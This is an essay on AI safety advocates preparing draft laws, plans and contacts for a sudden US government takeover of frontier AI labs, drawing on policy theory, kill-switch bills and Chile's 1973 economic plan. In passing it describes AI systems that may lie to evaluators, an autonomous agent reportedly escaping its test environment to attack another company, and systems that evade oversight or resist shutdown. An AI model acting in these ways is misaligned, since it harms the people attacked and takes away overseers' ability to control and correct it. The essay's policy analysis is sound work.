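# Contingency planning by AI safety advocates for a sudden government takeover of AI labs

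## What a sudden takeover would be, and the theory behind preparing for one

Contingency planning for a government takeover of AI labs is a political strategy that some AI safety advocates favor. AI safety advocates work to reduce the risk that very capable AI systems cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or because nobody can control them. Those who favor the strategy expect a crisis to push a government, especially that of the United States, into suddenly taking control of the frontier AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. Officials would have days or weeks to act, and would use whatever plans they could find. The advocates therefore propose to have plans, draft laws and trusted contacts ready, so that whatever the state does includes safety provisions. These are clauses that limit or check how people build or use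 dangerous AI, such as required testing, a power to halt training, or outside oversight.

The strategy depends on a guess about how governments will treat AI companies and a much older theory about how governments make policy in a crisis, neither of which is well established.

### From reporting duties to ownership

A government takeover here means any state action that moves decisions about a lab's models, staff and computing power from the company to the government. It doesn't require a change of ownership, because what matters for the strategy is who makes those decisions.

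Reporting duties are a borderline case under the definition, since they mostly give the government information. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make developers of powerful models hand over safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. The order left almost all decisions with the companies, but *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, treats it as an early step on a path that could end in nationalization, because it made exceptional government visibility into these companies normal. The next step is conditional permission, in which the government gets a say over some training runs and releases and over who may use the riskiest capabilities. Operational integration goes further, with classified development,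 government direction of a lab's computing capacity, and secure sites for selected models. In this account, outright nationalization becomes a serious option only after those measures have disappointed the government or after a crisis.

By 2024 writers on AI governance called most of this range soft nationalization, meaning growing state control through orders, contracts and rules while the company stays in private hands. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted that year that Washington would pull the labs together into something like a new Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The objections to this prediction were largely practical. The corporations behind several of the labs were worth over a trillion dollars each and had built AI into the rest of their business, so a seizure would provoke enormous legal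 and political resistance. The government could also get most of what it wanted for national security without full ownership. It could monitor a lab's daily operations, restrict its customers, ration its computing power, limit where its researchers could work next, or buy some of its shares.

One early reader objected that these obstacles only look large if AI is a normal technology. The reader argued that a government truly afraid of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would overcome legal and shareholder opposition or create an arrangement almost equivalent to nationalization. This objection seems right, if incomplete, and it matters here because contingency planners are preparing for a frightened government. Those who expected soft nationalization replied that officials' concern would probably build over several years, and that officials would try softer measures along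 the way.

According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to formal nationalization, but soft nationalization is already underway. In early 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons as uses of its models. A presidential order then created a voluntary process for labs to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. President Trump has also shown interest in public equity stakes in the labs, which would extend government involvement to ownership while leaving the companies mostly private.

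Four things could push Washington further, according to the same analysis. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold, for example in cyberattack or biology, especially if its own maker admits that general release is unsafe. Officials might learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability. The armed forces might come to depend so heavily on frontier models that they demand assured access and a right to override the company. Or there might be a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Military dependence would build up slowly, while a shock could arrive overnight. It matters more to the advocates that only some of these events would bring in officials whose main worry is that the models are dangerous. A general who needs the model, or a president who has just learned that China is ahead, would take control to get more AI sooner. The officials involved may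 have no interest in a power to halt training, which is a large part of the argument for having someone else propose it.

A takeover could be gradual, and The Cairo Review expects a staged escalation, but single steps can be very quick. When the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, officials, companies and intelligence agencies appear to have "improvised a decision process in real time." The Cairo Review expects soft nationalization to advance more through such responses than through legislation. It sees the danger in the United States as private labs remaining autonomous until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. China already steers its labs through licensing, procurement and party channels, so it would have more of the means of control in place when a crisis began.

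### The ideas lying around

The economist Milton Friedman gave the theory its most quoted form in 1982, in a new edition of his book *Capitalism and Freedom*. "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change," he wrote, and what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around." He thought the basic job of people like himself was to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until the impossible became inevitable. (The idea has a darker association with Chile, where a military government took up an economic program that economists had written in private.)

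Friedman held in that passage that only a crisis produces real change, and that the ideas available in a crisis shape the result. Contingency planners need the second claim, which could be true even if the first is false. If large changes also happen in quiet times, their drafts may still be useful, but the planners would have to explain why they are waiting for a crisis.

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a March 2025 post by a writer using the name JohnofCharleston, brought the argument to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. According to the post, meetings with policymakers are easy to get and often go well but lead to nothing, though newcomers to Washington commonly assume that getting the meeting is the hard part. Policymakers are waiting for an opening and think it is pointless to push a proposal before one comes. If an advocate asks them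 to try anyway, they conclude that the advocate doesn't understand their constraints and is "not serious", but they stay pleasant. This is especially true of proposals outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians currently regard as acceptable.

The author's advice has five steps. Advocates should wait for opportunities, understand how people are likely to perceive a new crisis, and let weak openings pass so they don't look like cranks. When a good enough crisis arrives, they should say that they predicted it and then point to a "binder of policy proposals." The author adds that it helps if the claim is true, and recommends publishing predictions and proposals in advance. One supporting example is income support during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States had something close to a universal basic income for some months, a policy few in Congress would have considered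 a year earlier.

Even the author accepts Friedman's claim only at "about 90% strength," doubting that crises are the only source of real change. Commenters were more skeptical. One asked whether the Trump administration was a counterexample, since it had made many changes from outside the Overton window without a crisis. Another pointed to the conservative legal movement and to renewable energy, whose supporters moved the window slowly and deliberately, and found policymakers willing to help once they said openly that this was the plan. A third saw a "dark side" to the binder, noting that any official in a crisis will have many binders to choose from, written by people who vary greatly in foresight and honesty. I think this last objection is the hardest to answer, because nothing in Friedman's model makes officials more likely to choose a good binder than a bad one.

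The post says little about AI, but commenters suggested possible AI crises. One imagined a lab or an outside tester going to Congress with proof that an unreleased system was dangerous. The same commenter worried more about events that nobody would treat as a crisis. A company might sell the dangerous system as a normal release. The public might see autonomous weapons used in an assassination as a new kind of bomb. If one country conquered another almost entirely with automated systems, the response might be stern letters at the United Nations and a call for stronger AI weapons at home.

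### Kingdon's three streams

Another commenter remarked that public policy scholars had studied this for decades, independently of Friedman. The main work is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US federal government takes up some proposals and ignores others. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), he described three separate streams of policymaking, which can run in any order and have to meet before much changes. He rejected the view that officials first notice a problem, then have their staff work out the options, and then choose the best.

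The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. That attention shifts abruptly, often after a sudden event, and has little to do with any objective measure of importance. Even a major event may not hold it for long unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds."

Solutions develop slowly in the policy stream. In a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces, Kingdon describes a community of researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers and at hearings. They propose an idea, draft a bill, amend it in response to the reaction and reintroduce it, often for years, until decision-makers find it familiar and acceptable, a process he calls softening up. Most proposals are dropped along the way. Those that survive tend to be workable in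 practice, fit the specialists' values, have tolerable expected costs, be acceptable to the public (or the part of it that counts), and have a reasonable chance of winning over elected officials. A power to halt an AI training run, for example, would have trouble meeting the first condition if no agency could tell when a run was dangerous, however much the public liked the idea.

The politics stream covers changes in motive and opportunity. The national mood shifts, an election changes the balance in Congress, interest groups gain or lose strength, and officials become willing to consider a proposal they would have refused a year earlier.

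When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which a government is willing to make a change it would normally refuse. Kingdon calls the people who connect solutions to problems policy entrepreneurs, and writes that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand." *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in pursuit of change. The window closes usually because attention has gone elsewhere. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution already exists, which strengthens the case for drafting early.

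The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how these parts work together. On March 24, 1989, the tanker spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska, making the public aware of a problem that specialists had long known about. The policy stream already held many proposals, since Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years without agreeing. Public anger at the damage gave members a reason to settle, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The political scientist Thomas Birkland describes this as the breaking of a logjam. If the same spill had happened in the early 1970s, the public would have been just as angry, but Congress would have had much less draft legislation to work from.

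### When attention rises and the law stays put

Scholars call a shock like the spill a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different kinds of disaster lead to different kinds of politics. Attention does not guarantee a new policy. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats why governments never adopt some policies that reach the agenda as a separate question, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* warns that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

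*Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) provides evidence on the other side, and the Exxon Valdez spill is one of the five disasters it covers. The others are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, and the gas leak at Bhopal in India. The study compared individual representatives' votes before and after each disaster, using records from 1973 to 2002. The disasters received heavy press coverage and Congress held significantly more hearings on regulation, yet the average representative became less likely to vote for environmental measures. The two findings about the spill are compatible, since a disaster can help a well-prepared bill become law without making legislators more sympathetic to the cause behind it. This is fairly encouraging for people who already have a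 bill drafted, but not for people hoping that a disaster will win Congress over.

In *Defocusing disasters?*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) looked for the same gap between attention and law in Europe. In early 1990 a cluster of windstorms struck the west of the continent within 35 days. They counted a country as hit by an extreme shock if its climate-related disasters that year exceeded its own average by four standard deviations. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands met that threshold. They compared the laws these four passed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions between 1980 and 2000 with those of twelve other Western European countries. Before the storms, the two groups followed the same flat trend. Afterwards the twelve began to pass such laws, while the four passed none until 1997, the year of the Kyoto agreement. On average the hard-hit countries ended up with 0.3 fewer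 laws each over the decade, a large difference given that the average country had passed only about 0.3.

Public concern, meanwhile, rose most where the damage was worst. In Luxembourg, where losses were 3 percent of national income, the share of people seriously worried about global warming rose by 30 percent, yet it was the only country in the comparison that did not increase its lawmaking. Galanis and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A disaster makes people want prevention because they think another disaster is more likely, but it also destroys wealth and occupies the government with rebuilding, which leaves less money and time for prevention. In their model, the second effect outweighs the first in the worst disasters.

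A comparison of four countries over one winter is weak evidence, and the authors offer it as an illustration, not as a test of cause. It is also unclear how far the mechanism applies to AI. If a lab announced that its model could design a pathogen, people would be frightened but nothing would be physically damaged, so the money and staff for a response would still be available. An AI-assisted attack that took down hospitals and power grids would be much more like a windstorm, because officials would be busy restoring service. Birkland's later work, which Galanis and colleagues cite, found that natural disasters prompt learning less reliably than man-made ones, and an AI disaster would presumably count as man-made.

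Crises also help other groups advance their plans. The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) summarizes work by Ethan Kaplan, Jörg Spenkuch and Haishan Yuan, who found that members of Congress side more often with special-interest donors immediately after natural disasters, when the public is looking elsewhere. In an AI emergency, the public would pay attention to AI but not to the individual clauses of legislation.

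### How far the theory reaches

Kingdon's model is better at explaining windows that have already opened than at predicting new ones. Cairney and Zahariadis say that the likelihood of major change is "difficult to predict" and that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. The model's terms are loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact, since one can say that the streams met if a law passed and that one was missing if it didn't. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply the framework, and they report the complaint that researchers share its vocabulary but not its definitions. An advocate can learn from the model that a familiar, workable draft improves the odds, but can't use it to estimate them.

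Kingdon's theory may also fit a sudden takeover poorly. He studied a system in which presidents raise problems but struggle to get large changes through Congress, with foreign policy as a possible exception. The executive branch can carry out much of soft nationalization under existing legal powers, and a president acting on national security grounds needs far fewer people to agree. In that setting, years of softening up may matter less, and one trusted official with a usable draft may matter more.

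### What advocates can prepare

The most obvious thing to prepare is a text that officials could adopt quickly. It may be model legislation, which is a law that outsiders write out in full for legislators to copy or adapt, or another ready-made plan, such as an executive order or an agreement between labs and government. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* advises campaigners of every kind to produce the solution before the problem has anyone's attention, because attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable answer.

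Advocates also prepare contacts who can receive their text. In *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong discussion about readiness for a time of much wider public concern, volunteers describe this work as getting a reply, answering until there is a meeting, then staying in touch, sending information and suggesting specific actions such as a motion or a vote. The aim is to have a low-level relationship in place before anybody needs it.

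A definition of the problem is harder to prepare in advance than a draft law. People could interpret the same AI-assisted attack as a failure of corporate security, a hostile act by China, or a sign that developers cannot control their models, and each interpretation calls for a different law. Advocates who want people to reach the third interpretation have to familiarize them with it beforehand and have the evidence ready when the attack happens.

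The last item is a runbook, a written list of who does what in the first hours and days, such as who calls which office, who sends which draft, and who checks the facts before anyone speaks to the press. None of the streams in Kingdon's theory covers this, but the need for it follows from how briefly policy windows stay open.

Advocates can do much of this in public, as the Friedman post recommends. Quiet preparation is drafting and contact-building that only the people doing it and a few chosen officials know about. An unread report on a think tank's website does not count, since anyone may find it and object. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much quiet preparation exists. In a LessWrong exchange, *At this risk of looking dumb or ignorant, I feel compelled to*, one participant guessed that the people who had gone to Washington over AI risk since about 2015 had "not much" planned for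 a large shift in opinion, but allowed that there might be more going on behind the scenes. Another recalled two prominent writers on AI risk saying that nobody special was working out of public view.

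## The plans and draft laws already written for an AI emergency

A good deal of material for an AI emergency has already been published, and advocates may be preparing more in private. Most of the published material is advice about what a government should be able to do. An official who turned to it in the first week of a crisis would still need lawyers to work out who may order each action and under which law. A smaller part is bill text that a member of Congress could introduce the same day. The difference matters to the strategy because officials could make the main decisions of a takeover before a recommendation could be turned into a statute.

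### Advice for a government that has to react

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US federal government could detect a sudden AI threat and respond in time. They borrowed their approach from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. For each threat, they set out to describe a plausible scenario, list how the government might detect it and what it could do in response, and identify what was missing. In their three scenarios, an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

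In the loss-of-control story, a company's earlier system made its AI research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. The company's evaluators doubt they could tell if the new system were lying, but the company hands much of its research over to it because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it. Some employees see a threat to national security and could warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

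Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that gap. Wasil and colleagues want a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with lab employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also want an emergency unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and alerts national security advisers, written plans for particular scenarios, and drills to test those plans. None of the ten would by itself let an official stop a company from doing anything. The paper also leaves the government to decide what would trigger its plans, so it is more useful for setting up an office before an emergency than for responding to one.

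*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) covers a scenario closer to the one contingency planners expect. It assumes that the US government has already brought the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain, into one project under its direct control. The report takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. Based on interviews with experts, it proposes seven features that would make such a project less dangerous, including rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, internal auditors, a division that tracks other countries' progress, and limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research.

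The report also sketches a legal route to such a project, using the president's powers under the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. If the government took enough of the country's computing power this way, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the result would be close to nationalization. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

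Under the proposals for reporting danger, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list, and each time "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grew by a set factor. Among the companies' own safety frameworks, OpenAI's called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

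The rules for pausing are less complete. Technical staff and leaders could each call an emergency halt, and the project would need a documented safety argument to pass each checkpoint, but Hastings-Woodhouse expects that setting the thresholds will take significant research. The board meant to restrain the project would get its legal authority from Congress. A president might be able to assemble the project within weeks under existing powers, while the board waited for legislation. The president could appoint an interim board, but could also overrule it.

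### Agreements to take off the shelf

A US government takeover of AI labs would not bind other countries. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international agreement on frontier AI is close to impossible at present. It gives three reasons: the United States and China put national advantage first, China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, and many other countries care more about getting access to the technology than about restricting it. The paper suggests that rapid progress may come only after a disaster has made inaction too damaging, such as a financial collapse caused by cascading AI failures, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system.

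Recommended preparations include "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and modular agreements that already specify prohibited risks. Governments would also give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and set conditions in advance for using emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability. Other preparations include technical means of shutting models down, back-channels like the Cold War hotlines, and explanations that the public could understand without panicking.

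According to Wilkinson and colleagues, four factors decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The first is framing, which determines whether people see an incident as one company's failure or as a threat to everyone. British policymakers, for example, presented COVID-19 as a security threat and could then use resources that were otherwise unavailable. The second is authority. A crisis tends to concentrate power in a few people, who can decide quickly if others accept their right to do so. If that right is contested, the response fragments. The third is an institutional pathway for decisions, such as a legal mandate, an international forum or an emergency procedure. Crises speed up the use of these pathways but rarely create them, and cooperation after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster succeeded partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed. The fourth is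 incentives, since a reform lasts only if enough of the important players want to keep it.

These factors differ when one government acts alone. An American president would have authority from the start, and the Defense Production Act and export controls would provide at least some pathways. Framing and incentives would be much less settled, and a safety provision that both the armed forces and the labs disliked would probably not last long after the emergency. If that is right, American advocates would need more than a finished draft.

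The evidence for the four factors is suggestive at best. Wilkinson and colleagues draw them mainly from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because all three set off major responses, comparing them can show why some responses were better than others, but not how often a crisis leads to no major response. Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises have reliably produced governance of some kind, but not reliably good governance. They also decline to say what good AI governance would contain, so whoever drafts the agreements would have to decide that.

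Their warning about exclusion is more persuasive. Developing and lower-income economies had little influence on the financial rules written after 2008, although the crisis had spread to many of them. A country that enters an AI emergency without a draft or a place in the negotiations may likewise have to accept rules that others write.

### Nationalization in two Senate drafts

At least one bill before Congress mentions nationalization. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the program would develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence.

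This would require a plan, but it would give nobody the power to seize a company. The program is to develop these options "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise," which leaves unclear whether the department should start writing at once or wait for signs. The bill doesn't say who would judge the likelihood. It defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could get around human control. A separate clause avoids some of the uncertainty by requiring a report to Congress within 360 days, updated yearly, with options for scenarios of "imminent concern."

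If Congress passed the bill a couple of years before a crisis, the government would have its own plan ready, based partly on classified tests that no outside group could run. Advocates would have less need to get a document to an official in time, but they would not control what the department wrote.

The rest of the U.S. Senate bill is more immediately coercive. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part in the program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. However, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it had failed every test. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

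The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which takes extinction risk very seriously, welcomed the bill. Its staff post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called it an "exciting step" and found only a handful of small issues. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had not passed it by February 2026.

By then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was circulating a much larger package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She released a summary in December 2025 and a discussion draft in March 2026, and had been working on the draft with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). A section-by-section summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Department of Energy. Hawley and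 Blumenthal had proposed a program with the same name in the same department, so Blackburn seems to have adopted theirs.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists the nationalization study among the core provisions that the think tank believes would do irreparable harm to American leadership in technology. The list also includes a clause declaring that training AI on copyrighted work is not fair use. That clause helps explain the endorsements from film studios, record companies and songwriters in Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The other endorsements there include parents' groups and a supporter who wanted the Energy Department to test the most advanced systems for strategic risks.

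Most of those groups supported the draft for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The provision for a study of nationalization could therefore become law with the support of a coalition that cared mainly about royalties and children's safety. It could also fail because opponents of the copyright clause would vote against the whole package.

### Shutdown bills and the summer of 2026

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the nearest thing to a ready emergency power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the bill, which would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the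 Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

Under a proposed House bill, a shutdown order would follow a loss of control, or unintended conduct by an AI system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to POLITICO's reading of the text, cited in *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026) from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company without a working kill switch would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order would pay up to $20 million a day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,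 part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

The bill's timing fits the theory of prepared plans unusually well. Its text has a drafting stamp of July 13, 2026, so drafting had begun before the AI company Hugging Face disclosed later that week that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and lawmakers cited the incident as evidence that voluntary safety planning was not enough. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, had statements of support ready when the bill came out.

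Four months later, the bill had not become law. Meanwhile, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had written his own shutdown bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September he asked for unanimous consent to advance it, but the Senate blocked the attempt, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. A single objection defeats such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

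*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three AI measures with no date for a vote: Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders, and a bipartisan bill from Hawley that appears to be the one with the nationalization clause. Senators of both parties expected none of them to advance, although the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, echoed Friedman's claim when he said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

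If Warner is right, an OpenAI model breaking out of its test environment and attacking another company was not such a moment, at least for Congress. In November, Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted the shutdown powers passed in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed by early January expire, but their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, which is one practical advantage of having a full draft.

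### Competing drafts

Other drafts that an official could adopt have different priorities. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

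By September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that combined the two aims. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A federal power to block models is close to what many safety advocates want, but if the federal agency were reluctant to use it, states would no longer be free to act in its place.

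Sanders has introduced an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public stakes in leading AI companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* opposes the bill, but notes that President Trump also thinks government stakes could benefit taxpayers and make the companies more responsible. The Forum expects government directors to create perverse incentives and slow innovation. The government could use a stake to press for caution or for higher profits, so the stake would not be a safety provision unless the law specified how to use it.

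An official choosing among these plans might simply take the one that already has sponsors from both parties, or the one that the companies would accept without suing. A draft that omits an important point may even be easier to adopt, because fewer people have a reason to object.

### Turning a recommendation into law

Turning advice into usable law takes more work than a reader of policy papers might expect. Most officials could agree with a proposal such as "The government should be able to halt a dangerous training run," but nobody could enforce it as written.

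The drafter has to begin by defining what the law covers. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a convenient starting point, but the definition is in the past tense, so it covers a system only after its training has used that many operations. A cluster performing 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the threshold. A power to halt training therefore has to cover runs that a developer plans to take past it. Lieu's bill identifies companies by revenue instead, which is easier to check but could miss a new lab with billions in investment and almost no revenue.

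The trigger is harder to define. Deaths and financial losses are relatively easy to establish, but a test based on them would usually come too late, because a model still in training may not have harmed anyone yet. "Loss of control" can occur earlier, but the U.S. Senate bill defines it to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which covers ordinary software bugs. That breadth does little harm in the bill, where the definition mostly determines what the testing program studies. If a power to halt training used the same definition, an official could stop almost any training run, and the company's lawyers would raise this in court. A narrower trigger could require evidence that the system had evaded oversight or resisted being shut down.

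Lieu's bill gives the decision to one cabinet secretary, who must consult two other officials but does not need their agreement. This allows a fast decision and makes clear who is responsible. It works less well after a takeover, when the lab may belong to another department and the president can settle any dispute between the two. Unless the clause explicitly covers the government's own projects, it may stop applying when the government takes over.

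A company also needs a way to appeal, and the drafter must decide whether the order stays in force during the appeal. Suspending it would let the lab keep training through the dangerous period, but leaving it in force with no deadline would let an official with poor evidence close a company for years. One compromise is to let the order take effect immediately and lapse within two weeks unless a court extends it.

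A flat daily fine burdens small companies much more than large ones. At $20 million a day, a lab with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take almost seven years to owe that much of its revenue, and might decide that finishing the training run was worth the fine. Setting the fine as a share of revenue avoids this problem.

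Expiry applies both to the individual order and to the power itself. A short sunset clause may end the power before the emergency arrives, while a power with no sunset can outlive the fear that justified it. The seven years in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are one possible choice. With these decisions made, the single sentence in the binder might become:

> If the Secretary finds in writing, from test results or a developer's own report, that an AI system in training has evaded human oversight or resisted shutdown, the Secretary may order the developer to suspend any training run that has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations or that the developer plans to take beyond that number. The order takes effect at once and binds federal agencies as well as companies. It lapses after 14 days unless a federal court hears the developer and extends the order for up to 90 days. A company that disobeys owes 1 percent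 of its annual revenue for each day of violation. This section expires seven years after enactment.

The clause still needs a lot of revision. It doesn't specify what should happen to existing copies of the model or how an inspector would confirm that the computers had stopped. It also assumes that someone can run a test that reliably detects evasion, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the science of evaluating AI models is still young.

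## Chile's economic plan of 1973, written in private and used by a military government

On September 11, 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's socialist president. The commanders had no economic program, but a group of Chilean economists had nearly finished one. Many of the economists, who were known as the Chicago Boys, had trained at the University of Chicago under a 1956 agreement with the Catholic University in Santiago. Their plan was nicknamed El Ladrillo, "the brick," because it was so heavy. The military dictatorship used the plan, which was much like the binder of proposals that contingency planners recommend for an AI emergency.

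### A plan drafted twice

Sergio de Castro, one of the plan's leading authors, gave the group's account in his *Prólogo* (1992), the preface to the published text. The first version dated from 1969, when business leaders who had taken an economics course from the group suggested a program for Jorge Alessandri, the right's candidate in the next presidential election. The economists wanted to open Chile to foreign trade, break up monopolies, free prices, and create a capital market and a new pension system. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed but wanted to move much more slowly, which the economists thought would fail. Alessandri called the difference mostly semantic, and de Castro could never say how much of the program Alessandri had accepted. Allende won the election, and the group went back to teaching.

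A few years later, one member, Emilio Sanfuentes, urged the others to update the work. Five of them drew up an outline, then brought in more colleagues in early 1973, and from March the group met about once a week in the evening. They argued at length over who should own the land, the banks, the mines and the companies that the state had taken over. On some of these questions they preferred a timely agreement to a range of options. De Castro thought that offering a range would only have caused confusion. Chapters on housing, public works and mining were left out of the text because their first drafts were still on the desk and in the typewriter on the day of the coup.

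Historians and participants disagree about who asked for the plan. By de Castro's account, only one member was in touch with the navy's high command, and the others did not suspect it and were astonished to find that the junta, the group of ruling commanders, had their document. The historian Gárate Chateau, in *La revolución capitalista de Chile*, writes that the navy commissioned the plan in 1972. Both accounts could be true if the member with naval contacts took on the commission and kept it from his colleagues. De Castro had served the dictatorship as a minister, so he had a reason to present the seminar as separate from the coup. Still, most of the authors may well have expected civilian readers, since a related team was sending studies of the economy to opposition members of Congress during the same months.

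Besides the navy, the CIA may also have sponsored the plan. In 1973 the CIA provided more than 75 percent of an opposition research organization's funding. According to CIA project files, the agency's collaborators helped prepare an overall economic plan on which the junta based its most important decisions. That description fits El Ladrillo but doesn't name it.

Accounts differ on how quickly the program reached the new government. Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* says the 189-page program was on the desk of every major figure in the new government the morning after the coup. According to the text's own foreword, Centro de Estudios Públicos' *Presentación*, the national planning office distributed about 200 numbered copies in the third week of September. A few copies may have circulated earlier, but the main distribution seems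 to have come after the authors' allies had taken charge of that office.

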